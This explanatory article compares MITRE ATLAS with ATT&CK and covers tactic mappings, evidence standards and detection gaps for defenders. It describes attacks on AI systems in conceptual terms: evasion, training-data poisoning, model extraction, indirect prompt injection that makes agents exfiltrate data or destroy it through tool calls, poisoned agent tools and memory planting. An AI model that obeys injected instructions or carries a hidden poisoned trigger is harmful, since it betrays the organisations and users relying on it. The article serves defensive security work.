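# Using AI threat frameworks such as MITRE ATLAS in a security programme built on ATT&amp;CK

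## ATT&amp;CK programmes, attacks on AI systems and the ATLAS framework

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of how attackers behave in computer networks. It describes their goals at each stage of an intrusion and the methods they use to reach them. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, maintains the catalogue and bases its entries on observed intrusions. MITRE (2026) described ATT&CK as a common language for "threat-informed defense", which means choosing defences based on what real attackers do. Many security teams have built their daily work on that idea. Analysts tag threat reports with ATT&CK identifiers, engineers write detection rules against the same identifiers, and testers reproduce the attacks behind them.

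MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a newer catalogue from the same organisation, covering attacks on AI systems. It is laid out like ATT&CK, so ATT&CK users can find their way around it, but the attacks themselves are less familiar. An attacker may corrupt the data an AI system learns from, or leave instructions on a web page for an AI assistant to read and follow, and neither requires malware or a stolen password. How well such attacks fit into an ATT&CK programme depends on what the programme does from day to day.

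### One technique, from threat report to coverage map

PowerShell, for example, is the scripting language that comes with Windows. Administrators use it every day, and attackers use it because it is already on the machine and can fetch and run other programs. ATT&CK's identifier for its abuse is T1059.001.

A *tactic* in ATT&CK is what an attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an attack. In the Execution tactic, for example, the attacker is trying to run their own code on somebody else's machine. A *technique* is a way of achieving a tactic, such as T1059, which covers the abuse of command and script interpreters. A *sub-technique* is a narrower variant, marked by digits after the point, so T1059.001 covers PowerShell. A *procedure* is the specific way an attacker carried out a technique in one case. For example, a criminal group's procedure might be to send an e-mail attachment that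 starts PowerShell with an encoded command, which then downloads a second program.

The analyst has to translate the report's prose into the identifier. One talk at MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, a conference on the framework, went through this step using research from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. The speakers covered extraction by hand and with AI assistance, and stressed the difference between what a human intruder did and what the malware does by itself. That difference matters later because malware, unlike a human intruder, tends to repeat itself. They then ranked techniques by how common, damaging and visible to the defender they are, and wrote detection rules for the highest-ranked ones.

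Detection rules search log records, such as those from Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that logs each new process on a Windows machine together with the command that started it. The engineer might write a rule that raises an alert whenever an e-mail or word-processing program starts PowerShell with an encoded command, and tag the rule T1059.001. Many teams write such rules in Sigma, an open format that can be converted into the query languages of different log systems.

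Someone then has to test whether the rule fires. Atomic Red Team, an open library from the security company Red Canary, contains small tests that each reproduce one ATT&CK technique. Red Canary's *Atomic Newsletter* (2026) points to a write-up by Nedheesh Hasija, an analyst who ran the test for T1059.001 in a home lab and used Sysmon to detect the malicious PowerShell activity. This step therefore doesn't need a large team or budget, at least for a technique with a ready-made test. If no alert appears, either the log is missing or the rule is wrong, and the engineer goes back a step.

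The team records the result in ATT&CK Navigator, a MITRE tool that displays the whole catalogue as a grid with tactics as columns and techniques as cells. The team colours the cells according to what it can detect. The grid is saved as a "layer" file that records each technique's identifier, tactic and colour, along with a comment. MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026) is a layer file, although its colours mark changes to the catalogue rather than an organisation's defences. Its header also gives the ATT&CK version, 19.2, which matters because MITRE may later change or withdraw the entries that the identifiers refer to.

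A green cell can overstate how well a technique is detected. The *Blog Posts* of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, MITRE's research arm for joint projects with companies, include a study of 144 Sigma rules for Windows Security logs. It concluded that ATT&CK tags alone do not show how deep or how good the detection is. For example, the cell for T1059.001 is green even though the rule above, which catches an encoded command from an e-mail attachment, misses an intruder who types a plain PowerShell command after logging in.

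### What else ATT&CK contains

ATT&CK also has entries for defenders. A *mitigation* is a measure that prevents a technique from working or limits what it can do, such as allowing only signed scripts to run. In version 18, released in October 2025, MITRE replaced its earlier detection notes with two new kinds of object, as Expert Insights' *MITRE Reveals “Detection Overhaul” In ATT&CK v18* reported. A *detection strategy* describes the general approach to detecting a technique. An *analytic* gives the detection logic for one platform, so one strategy can have separate analytics for Windows and Linux. The engineer's Sigma rule is, in effect, a local version of an analytic.

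The catalogue is large. Its Enterprise part, which covers office networks and cloud services (there are separate parts for mobile devices and industrial control systems), had the following size in version 20, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026):

| Enterprise ATT&CK v20, 13 October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 |
| Techniques | 227 |
| Sub-techniques | 479 |
| Mitigations | 44 |
| Detection strategies | 703 |
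| Analytics | 1,770 |
| Data components (kinds of record, such as process creation) | 106 |

The release has 706 techniques and sub-techniques, with nearly one detection strategy for each and about two and a half analytics per strategy. An engineer working on an ordinary intrusion technique therefore seldom starts from nothing. The release also has profiles of 178 attacker groups and 57 campaigns, which a team can use to see which techniques its likely opponents have used.

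MITRE has released a major version of ATT&CK every April and October since at least version 14 in October 2023. According to its *Version History*, the smaller releases in between correct typos and data and typically add no new content.

### Attacks on AI systems

An AI model gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote, so attackers can exploit some weaknesses that ordinary software does not have.

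In *evasion*, the attacker changes the model's input rather than the model itself. Many malware detectors use a classifier, a model that sorts files into harmful and harmless. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, gives the usual example, in which the attacker modifies malware, without changing what it does, until the classifier labels it harmless.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, while the model is learning. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, learned from whatever the public typed to it, so users could poison it without breaking into any system. They fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day.

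*Model extraction* means copying a model by querying it and training another model on its outputs. For example, if a bank's fraud-scoring model is reachable over the internet, an attacker can submit many invented transactions, record the scores, and train a second model on the pairs until it behaves like the first. In an older ATLAS description, preserved by the threat-sharing project MISP, the attacker likewise uses the victim model's outputs as labels to train a model offline, and the copy helps in preparing further attacks. The attacker can practise evasion on the copy indefinitely without the bank seeing the failed attempts.

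Language models have a distinct weakness because they receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads while working. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on other systems. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and listed web search results, messages and third-party add-ons as places from which injected instructions reach the agent, which then executes them.

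An attacker's gains depend on the agent's tools. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, describes how an agent can send confidential data out of an organisation through an ordinary tool call (a request to run a function). The data travel in the text of an e-mail or in a field of a customer record, and the call looks like legitimate work. Tools can also destroy data, and one of the ATLAS techniques that Zenity describes from the first update of 2026 is *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0101). Attackers may also supply the tools themselves. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0104) covers attackers uploading tools that contain a prompt injection to public registries, where others may install them.

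All of these are *attacks on AI*, because an AI system is the target or the route. In an *AI-enabled attack*, the attacker uses AI as a tool, whatever the target. For example, a criminal might have a language model write phishing e-mails to an accounts department, which need not use any AI itself. The two kinds of attack leave evidence in different places. The phishing e-mails still pass through the mail system, where existing rules may catch them. To investigate a prompt injection, the team needs to know what input the model received and which tools it then called, and existing logs may record neither. Some incidents are both kinds at once, such as when an attacker uses one model to write injections against another.

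ATT&CK and ATLAS do not divide neatly into one framework for AI-enabled attacks and another for attacks on AI. MITRE says the additions to Enterprise ATT&CK in version 20 include both "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques. The same release adds a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, which, judging by that description, is an AI-enabled attack.

### How ATLAS developed

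ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors. The ATLAS website opened in June 2021. Its first data set contained 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies, according to the release notes (MITRE, 2021). MITRE imported 14 of the tactics and several of the techniques from version 9 of Enterprise ATT&CK.

ATLAS also has 16 tactics in 2026, though the number changed in between. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for release 2026.07, gives a creation date for each tactic. Two date from May 2021 and ten from January 2022, when MITRE apparently began to write its own AI-specific versions of the tactics it had imported. Privilege Escalation and Credential Access followed in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement in October 2025.

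Much of the recent growth came from a project named Secure AI, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, listed fifteen partners in its first phase:

- **Finance:** Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Standard Chartered and FS-ISAC, the financial sector's body for sharing threat information.
- **Health care and telecommunications:** HCA Healthcare and Verizon Business.
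- **Technology, security and consulting:** AttackIQ, BlueRock, Booz Allen Hamilton, Cato Networks, CrowdStrike, Fujitsu, HiddenLayer, Intel and Microsoft.

Several of them brought problems from their own field. Booz Allen Hamilton collected material on membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. HiddenLayer's researchers had hidden ransomware inside an open-source image-recognition model, and Intel argued for logging every access to models. The phase also produced a site where trusted organisations can share anonymised reports of AI incidents. Among the new techniques was Publish Hallucinated Entities, which exploits language models' tendency to invent things, such as the name of a software package. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for people to download the package the model recommended. Colter and colleagues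 also committed to updating ATLAS whenever a new version of ATT&CK appears.

ATLAS began covering attacks on AI agents in depth with data version 5.0.0, in September 2025. MITRE worked with Zenity to adapt 14 techniques and sub-techniques from the company's open list of attacks on agents. Some give an attacker lasting influence, for example by planting instructions in an agent's memory that carry over into later conversations. Others involve reconnaissance, such as finding out which tools an agent has and which events trigger it, or collecting passwords from internal documents that the agent can search. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) also records that an older entry, LLM Plugin Compromise, was renamed AI Agent Tool Invocation, so rules tagged with the old name would no longer have matched the catalogue.

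AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100), another addition of early 2026, uses visual cues or embedded text on a web page to lure an AI-driven browser into clicking a link or copying malicious code. Although the victim is new, the method is close to the way fraudulent pages have long tricked people, and a defender who knows web-based social engineering will recognise much of it. Zenity presents the technique as a class of attack that traditional security models lack, but it sells protection against the attacks it helped to define and has an interest in their looking new.

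Work on ATLAS sped up in 2026. On 9 February, MITRE published its investigation of OpenClaw, with seven techniques that it considered new. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) explained that the team had mapped the incidents to ATLAS and charted each attack, looking for chokepoints, the techniques on which attackers rely. In May, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) reported in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. They also announced the end of the latest phase of Secure AI and credited the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Ten of this phase's sixteen members had stayed on from the first phase, and the newcomers were Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank,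 Siemens and Sopra Steria. BlueRock, Cato Networks, FS-ISAC, HiddenLayer and Intel were no longer listed.

### The parts of ATLAS and its current size

ATLAS tactics are similar to ATT&CK's, and 14 of the 16 refer to an ATT&CK counterpart. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are the oldest. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker gains access to a model, from querying it over the internet to having its internal parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the target model or crafting the data that will deceive it.

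The first technique in the file, Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000), shows what an entry contains. It describes an attacker who reads publications to learn how an organisation uses AI. The entry has a description, creation and modification dates, a link to T1596 in ATT&CK, and a field for the kind of system concerned, with values such as Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise. It also has a maturity label (Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized) for the strength of the evidence behind the technique. Sub-techniques have their own maturity labels. Here, searching pre-print repositories is labelled Demonstrated and searching technical blogs only Feasible.

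Mitigations in ATLAS are security concepts and classes of technology that can stop a technique from succeeding. For the OpenClaw injections, MITRE named two: guardrails on the model, and restrictions on the tools an agent may call while it handles untrusted data. *Case studies* each describe one attack and link every step to a technique. Some are real incidents and others are exercises by researchers and red teams (teams that attack a system with its owner's permission), so a case study does not in itself prove that criminals use a method. ShadowRay, which Colter and colleagues singled out, was a real incident that harmed AI systems through an ordinary flaw, a missing authorisation check. Ray, a widely used system for running AI workloads, had an interface that accepted jobs without checking who had sent them. Over seven months, unknown attackers used it to steal sensitive information and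 to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

Ecosyste.ms' *ATLAS tactics, techniques, and case studies data* reproduces MITRE's late-2025 description of the data, which lists these four kinds of object but no counterpart to ATT&CK's detection strategies and analytics. This is a gap for a team used to starting from an analytic.

The size of the ATLAS catalogue varies by month. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* takes its figures for version 5.1.0 from MITRE's changelog. For release 2026.05, MITRE (2026) gives the number of tactics and techniques, and CyberDefenders gives the other figures.

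| ATLAS release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | not given | 13 | MITRE |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 | MITRE |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 | Vectra AI |
| 2026.05 (May 2026) | 16 | 101 | about 70 | not given | 57 | MITRE, CyberDefenders |

The number of techniques grew by half in the eight months to May 2026. The July release, 2026.07, still has 16 tactics.

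Secondary sites are unreliable sources for ATLAS counts, identifiers and dates. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, lists 170 techniques without naming a release, and appears to have included sub-techniques in the count. Practical DevSecOps' *MITRE ATLAS Framework Guide Securing AI Systems* lists Command and Control as AML.TA0015, added in November 2025. In MITRE's file, that identifier belongs to Lateral Movement, while Command and Control is AML.TA0014 and dates from April 2024. A detection rule that used the guide's identifier would report the wrong tactic.

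Counting from MITRE's data file and recording the release is safer, but the file's layout changed in 2026. MITRE's sample code for the older format looks for tactics inside a list of matrices, but the 2026.07 file has them at the top level, so a script from 2025 needs rewriting before it can read the new releases.

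## Where ATLAS and ATT&amp;CK overlap and where they differ

Of the 16 tactics in ATLAS, 14 have an ATT&CK counterpart. Some attacks share only a name across the two frameworks, but others are also alike in detail, and the team's existing detections should still work for those.

### The tactics side by side

The table below comes from MITRE's data file for ATLAS release 2026.07 (July 2026). The right-hand column paraphrases each definition.

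| ATLAS tactic | ATT&CK tactic it refers to | What the attacker is after |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (AML.TA0002) | TA0043 | Information about the AI system and the victim's AI research |
| Resource Development (AML.TA0003) | TA0042 | AI artifacts, infrastructure, accounts or capabilities to use later |
| Initial Access (AML.TA0004) | TA0001 | Entry to the AI system, which may be a network, a mobile device or a sensor |
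| **AI Model Access (AML.TA0000)** | none | Some level of access to a model |
| Execution (AML.TA0005) | TA0002 | Running malicious code embedded in AI artifacts or software |
| Persistence (AML.TA0006) | TA0003 | Keeping a foothold through AI artifacts or software |
| Privilege Escalation (AML.TA0012) | TA0004 | Higher permissions |
| Defense Evasion (AML.TA0007) | TA0005 | Avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software |
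| Credential Access (AML.TA0013) | TA0006 | Account names and passwords |
| Discovery (AML.TA0008) | TA0007 | Knowledge of the victim's AI environment |
| Lateral Movement (AML.TA0015) | TA0008 | Reaching other systems in the AI environment |
| Collection (AML.TA0009) | TA0009 | AI artifacts and related information |
| **AI Attack Staging (AML.TA0001)** | none | An attack tailored to the target model |
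| Command and Control (AML.TA0014) | TA0011 | Control over compromised AI systems |
| Exfiltration (AML.TA0010) | TA0010 | Theft of AI artifacts or information about the AI system |
| Impact (AML.TA0011) | TA0040 | Manipulating, interrupting, destroying or eroding confidence in AI systems and data |

ATLAS has a counterpart for each of the 14 tactics that Enterprise ATT&CK had until April 2026. MITRE then split Defense Evasion (TA0005) in two in ATT&CK version 19, but ATLAS still refers to TA0005, so the frameworks' tactics no longer match exactly.

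The two frameworks' tactic identifiers are easy to confuse. Only Collection and Exfiltration have the same number in both. AML.TA0005 is Execution in ATLAS, for instance, but TA0005 is Defense Evasion in ATT&CK, so a script that drops the "AML." prefix would record the execution of a malicious model file as Defense Evasion.

The two tactics without a counterpart reflect a different kind of attacker. ATT&CK mostly describes people who break into a network, but someone attacking a model may not need to break in. MITRE's definition of AI Model Access includes using a product that contains a model and having access to the physical place where a model's data are collected. A bank customer with an ordinary account can therefore have model access, and so can someone who holds an object up to a camera that feeds an image classifier.

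Attackers can do some AI Attack Staging work offline, on their own computers, which MITRE notes makes it difficult to mitigate. ATT&CK's Resource Development also includes preparation that the victim never sees, such as renting a server, but a copied model, unlike a rented server, is useful mainly against the model it was copied from. MITRE also counts poisoning the target model as staging, and this can leave evidence in the victim's own systems, so a team would be wrong to assume that nothing in this tactic can be detected.

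### How a borrowed tactic changes when the target is a model

MITRE copied some ATT&CK tactics into ATLAS almost unchanged. Privilege Escalation still means gaining higher permissions, with root and local administrator accounts among the examples, and Credential Access still covers keylogging. Neither definition mentions AI. The definition of Execution opens with code hidden in AI artifacts but keeps a PowerShell script as its example. AI systems mostly run on ordinary servers, so existing detections on those servers remain useful.

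Persistence differs more between the two frameworks. In ATT&CK, an attacker persists by keeping a way back into a system, such as a scheduled task that restarts their program after each reboot. The ATLAS definition includes this but adds that attackers often leave behind poisoned training data or a manipulated model. For example, an attacker might break into a training server, alter some of the data and leave. The responders find the intrusion, rebuild the server and reset every password, which would normally end the attack. But if they retrain the model on the same data, it will learn from the attacker's changes even though the attacker no longer has access to the network.

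Defense Evasion is narrower in ATLAS than in ATT&CK, where it traditionally covered any way of avoiding detection, such as deleting logs. The ATLAS definition opens with avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as a malware classifier. That definition is a poor fit for an attacker deleting logs on a model server, so an analyst would do better to use the ATT&CK entry.

Lateral Movement means the same thing in both frameworks, but in ATLAS it covers new destinations such as model registries (stores of finished models), vector databases (which hold documents so that an AI system can search them by meaning) and training pipelines. MITRE also lists AI agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than a standard user account. An existing rule that detects an intruder moving between Windows machines may not detect one who reaches the finance system through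 an agent.

The Impact tactic in ATLAS includes eroding confidence in an AI system, which can have the same practical result as destroying data. A bank that no longer trusts its fraud model's scores may have to switch the model off, even if every server behind it is working normally.

### Four relations between techniques

Techniques are harder to compare than tactics because there are more of them and their names are less reliable. The security company Trend Micro (2025) reproduced the ATLAS matrix as of 15 May 2025 in *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* ("What is MITRE ATLAS?"), with entries adapted from ATT&CK in blue text and entries specific to AI in red. The two colours are enough for a first look, but they don't separate an AI version of a familiar attack from an entirely new one, or show where the two frameworks use the same word differently. Distinguishing four relations between ATLAS and ATT&CK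 techniques is more useful for deciding whether existing work carries over.

| Relation | ATLAS technique | Nearest ATT&CK entry |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, with a link | Search Victim-Owned Websites (AML.T0003) | Search Victim-Owned Websites (T1594) |
| Same behaviour, with a link | Active Scanning (AML.T0006) | Active Scanning (T1595) |
| Specialised form | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) | Data Destruction (T1485) |
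| Specialised form | AI Service API (AML.T0096) | Web Service (T1102) |
| Specialised form | AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) |
| Shared word, different meaning | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Defense Evasion (TA0005) |
| Shared word, different meaning | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Process Injection (T1055) |
| Shared word, different meaning | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | ARP Cache Poisoning (T1557.002) |
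| No counterpart | Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) | none |
| No counterpart | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | none |

MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, the data file for ATLAS version 5.1.0 (November 2025), contains the links for the first two techniques. The other pairings are a judgement based on names and descriptions, not MITRE's own mapping. A team should check the identifiers in the releases it uses before copying them.

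When ATLAS and ATT&amp;CK describe the same behaviour, most existing work still applies. An attacker who reads a company's website to learn about its AI products leaves the same web-server records as one who reads it to learn about its offices. But ATLAS can add new behaviour to a shared technique. Its description of Active Scanning includes sending e-mails to an organisation's service addresses and inspecting the replies for signs that an AI agent manages the inbox, which a rule that looks for port scans would not detect.

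Linked techniques can also describe different things. Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) in ATLAS has the same name as T1596 in ATT&CK and refers to it. But T1596 covers searches of internet infrastructure records, such as domain registrations and digital certificates, while the ATLAS technique covers searches of research papers and technical blogs. An analyst who treats the two as interchangeable would credit the team with monitoring it has never done.

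In specialised forms, the attacker has the same purpose but uses different means. According to Vectra AI's description of the ATLAS case study on the SesameOp backdoor, for example, the attackers used the interface of a legitimate AI assistant service as a covert channel for controlling their malware, so they did not have to build a control server. Attackers have long hidden such traffic in ordinary web services, and ATT&CK covers the practice under T1102. Defenders who already investigate servers that connect to unexpected web services only have to include AI services in those checks, though this is harder in a company where hundreds of programs use them legitimately.

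Less carries over for AI Supply Chain Compromise. Checking where a software package came from and whether someone has altered it makes as much sense for a downloaded model. Scanning the model for known vulnerabilities does not help much, because harmful behaviour the model has learned is spread across millions of numbers and does not look like faulty code.

ATT&CK and ATLAS both use the words "injection" and "poisoning", but for different techniques, which causes confusion mainly in searches and conversations. Process injection, in ATT&CK, means running code inside another program's memory, whereas prompt injection, in ATLAS, doesn't have to run any code. ARP cache poisoning, in ATT&CK, corrupts the table that computers on a local network use to find one another, whereas data poisoning, in ATLAS, corrupts training data. A manager who asks whether the team "covers injection" or "covers poisoning"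 could get a truthful yes about a different technique from the one they meant.

Evasion is the most confusing of these words because its two meanings sometimes coincide. Evading a model means making it give the wrong answer, while evading defences means staying undetected. If the model is a malware detector, one act does both. In ATLAS case study AML.CS0003, for example, researchers got malware past an AI-based security product from Cylance. If the model approves loans, an applicant who manipulates its input has evaded the model but may not be hiding from anyone.

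A team has to start from scratch on ATLAS techniques that have no ATT&CK counterpart. An attacker trains a proxy model on their own hardware, so the victim sees at most the queries used to collect its training data. Adversarial data are harmful only because of how a model processes them. The altered image or file may be valid by every other test, with no malicious code for existing tools to find.

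How some ATLAS techniques relate to ATT&CK depends on the procedure. If an attacker poisons a model by changing records in the victim's own database, ATT&CK's Data Manipulation (T1565) describes the act reasonably well. If the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and waits for someone to download it, T1565 does not fit. It is therefore safer to classify each case by what happened than to give the technique one fixed classification.

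### How many ATLAS techniques link to ATT&CK

MITRE records its own links between the two frameworks in a field of the data file. The share of techniques with that field depends heavily on what one counts, which limits its use as a measure of overlap.

The share of ATLAS techniques that link to ATT&CK depends on whether one counts sub-techniques. Of the first ten technique entries in version 5.1.0, three (30%) have a link: Search Open Technical Databases, Search Victim-Owned Websites and Active Scanning. Four of the ten are sub-techniques, none of which has a link, so the share rises to 50% if one counts only the six main techniques.

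MITRE has also been adding links to ATT&CK. The first seven entries in the file for release 2026.07 are all among those ten, and three of them have a link, up from one in November 2025. The two new links are on the sub-techniques for pre-print repositories and technical blogs, which now refer to T1596, as their parent technique does. Another sub-technique, Journals and Conference Proceedings (AML.T0000.000), still has no link, and the descriptions give no obvious reason for the difference. A missing link therefore doesn't show that a technique is unique to AI.

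These percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole catalogue, because they come from the first entries in the file rather than a random sample. Those entries also all concern reconnaissance or gathering resources, where attacks on AI probably look most like other attacks.

A short script can produce the full figure for any release. It should split the entries under "techniques" into techniques and sub-techniques, count the total and the number with an ATT&CK reference in each group, and save the counts with the release number. The reference field was called "ATT&CK-reference" in version 5.1.0 but is "attack-reference" in 2026.07, so a script that looks for the old name in the newer release would wrongly show no overlap between ATLAS and ATT&CK.

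### Different standards of evidence

ATT&CK and ATLAS also differ in what they accept as evidence. In its guidance for ATT&CK contributors, MITRE asks anyone who reports that a group or piece of software uses a technique to supply at least one public reference, and it gives priority to cases with clear public reporting. As a result, an attack that victims have kept quiet about may be common but appear rarely in ATT&CK, or not at all.

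ATLAS accepts more. MITRE's fact sheet on the framework gives its basis as observed attacks together with realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. The maturity labels go a step further and make room for academic work. In September 2025, MITRE defined them as follows:

- **Feasible:** the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system has shown it to be effective.
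- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

Of the ten entries from version 5.1.0, two are Realized, six Demonstrated and two Feasible. Only the two Realized entries would pass an ATT&CK-style test. The sample is again too small and uniform to support broad conclusions about the catalogue, particularly since reconnaissance often leaves no trace for an investigator to report. But it shows that the lower standard affects ordinary entries, not just a few unusual ones.

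There is a good case for the lower standard. MITRE says in its fact sheet that it developed ATLAS to raise awareness and readiness. A catalogue limited to techniques seen in public incidents would be of little help to a company deploying its first AI agent, because researchers often find a weakness in a new kind of system before criminals have much reason to exploit it.

A defender can infer less about real attacks from an entry in ATLAS than from one in ATT&CK. A team that can't detect PowerShell abuse (T1059.001) has a gap that real intruders use, whereas a team that can't detect a Feasible technique in ATLAS may have a gap that nobody has tried to use outside a laboratory. A single coverage figure for both frameworks would count these gaps equally. The maturity filter that Cunningham and Dotter announced in May 2026 helps because a team can use it to view only the Realized techniques,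 which are the closest match in ATLAS to ATT&CK's standard.

ATT&CK also connects its techniques to particular attackers in a way that ATLAS does not. Trend Micro pointed out that the ATLAS matrix had case studies in place of ATT&CK's groups, software and campaigns, although some of these include such details. According to MITRE, version 20 of Enterprise ATT&CK (13 October 2026) lists 842 pieces of software alone, while ATLAS had 57 case studies in May 2026. To learn from ATLAS what its likely attackers do, a bank would have to read the case studies and decide which victims resembled it.

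### Probability, timing and what gets damaged

Attacks on language models are less predictable than a PowerShell command, which will usually work on a machine tomorrow if it works there today. A model normally picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same injected instruction may fail nine times and work on the tenth.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an illustrative success rate of 5%, sixty attempts give the attacker about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula is only a rough guide because real attempts are not fully independent. A model that resists one wording will probably resist similar ones. But the formula shows why stopping 95% of injections can be weak protection against an attacker who can automate them.

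A classifier, by contrast, normally gives the same file the same verdict each time. The attacker doesn't know which altered version will get past it, but can reduce that uncertainty by testing versions on a copy of the model.

ATLAS's maturity labels do not show how reliably a technique works or whether it still works after the developer has updated the model. MITRE's definition of Demonstrated sets no minimum success rate, so the label alone doesn't distinguish a technique that works nearly every time from one that works occasionally.

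Timing differs too. Investigators can hope to find the start of most intrusions in their logs, perhaps a few weeks before the alert. With poisoning, the attacker may take the decisive step long before the victim has a system to attack. An attacker might publish a poisoned dataset in January. A developer downloads it in June, trains a model over the summer and deploys it in the autumn. The following spring, somebody sends the input that triggers the hidden behaviour. By then the developer may have deleted the records of the download, and it never had logs from the public website where the attacker published the dataset.

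This difference in timing is one of degree, since ATT&CK also covers compromised software that reaches its victims months later. Poisoning can also be quick when a model keeps learning from the public, as Microsoft's Tay did. How far back an investigation has to go depends on when the particular model learns and from what.

An attacker may also damage a model rather than a machine. ATT&CK programmes usually organise alerts by host or account, and responders start by isolating the host or disabling the account. Suppose a poisoned fraud model approves any payment with a certain reference code. The hosts have no malware, every account belongs to the right person, and the software running the model works as designed. Isolating the server would stop the fraudulent approvals, but it would also stop all fraud checks. Responders need an earlier version of the model that they have reason to trust,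 and a way to test whether it behaves differently.

The model's owner has to take part in the response. A security analyst can tell that a server is sending data to an unknown address, but usually can't tell whether a 3% rise in approved payments is an attack, a seasonal change or a mistake in the last round of training.

### The claim that 70% of mitigations already exist

Vectra AI claims that about 70% of ATLAS mitigations map to existing security controls and that the other 30% require new controls specific to AI.

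The 70 per cent figure is unsupported. Vectra AI credits it to a guide by ThreatConnect, which sells threat-intelligence software, but does not explain how it was calculated. Nor does it list the mitigations that map, name the set of controls, or give the ATLAS version. The version matters because the catalogue grew from 26 mitigations to 32 between September and November 2025, so 70 per cent could mean about 18 mitigations or about 22.

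Vectra AI's account of ATLAS contains other errors, so it would be unwise to accept the 70% figure without checking it. The account lists the number of tactics ATLAS inherits from ATT&CK as 14 in one place and 13 in another. Its table of the 16 tactics omits Lateral Movement and gives AI Model Access the ID AML.TA0004, which belongs to Initial Access in MITRE's file. The company also sells detection products to security teams, and it uses the 70% figure to argue that adding ATLAS to their current work is practical.

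Even a well-documented figure would need a definition of "map". After its OpenClaw investigation, MITRE advised restricting the tools that an agent may call while it handles untrusted data. On paper, this mitigation maps to an existing control, because almost every organisation already restricts what its user accounts can do. But if the agent runs under an employee's account, it can do whatever the employee can, including sending e-mail to strangers, so the existing control does not stop the attack.

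A team can get a more useful number by checking, for each mitigation in the current release, whether the organisation has a control of this kind and whether that control applies to a particular AI system as configured today. The share of mitigations that pass the first check might well be 70% or higher. The share that pass the second is the one that matters for a budget, and it is probably much lower in an organisation that has only recently begun to use AI agents. Neither share measures detection, because a mitigation that maps perfectly to an existing control still doesn't alert the SOC when somebody tries to get round it.

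### One matrix or two

Since the frameworks share so much of their structure, and one organisation maintains both, it is reasonable to ask why they are separate.

MITRE describes the ATLAS techniques as complementary to ATT&CK in its fact sheet, and uses similar words in the notes to its data, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Cunningham and Dotter gave the reason in their May 2026 announcement, writing that traditional security models are essential but don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. Vectra AI also recommends using both frameworks.

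In its *MITRE ATLAS* entry, the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) also describes ATLAS as more focused than ATT&CK and designed to complement it. It has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. It recommends ATLAS cautiously, listing it under "Assess" rather than telling readers to adopt it outright.

One argument for merging the two frameworks is that a single attack can span both. If an intruder steals a password, reaches a training server and copies a model, the analyst has to describe that attack with two sets of identifiers. Separate frameworks also mean keeping fourteen pairs of nearly identical tactics consistent, and the split of Defense Evasion shows how easily they diverge. The boundary is already blurred, because MITRE has added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK itself. A merged Enterprise matrix would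 need only two more columns than the present 15, and a SOC manager would have a single matrix to explain to the board.

The main argument against merging the catalogues is that they have different standards of evidence. If MITRE merged them and kept ATT&CK's standard, it would have to drop the techniques that exist only as research or demonstrations, which are often the ones a defender can still prepare for. If it kept the ATLAS standard, a technique's inclusion in ATT&CK would no longer mean that attackers are known to use it, and many detection programmes rely on that meaning. MITRE could add maturity labels, but it would then have to label each of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in Enterprise ATT&CK.

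ATLAS is also updated more often than ATT&CK. ATT&CK's two major releases a year suit teams that have hundreds of rules to review each time, while ATLAS's monthly releases let MITRE add new attacks sooner. A shared schedule would either delay new ATLAS techniques or require ATT&CK users to check their mappings every month.

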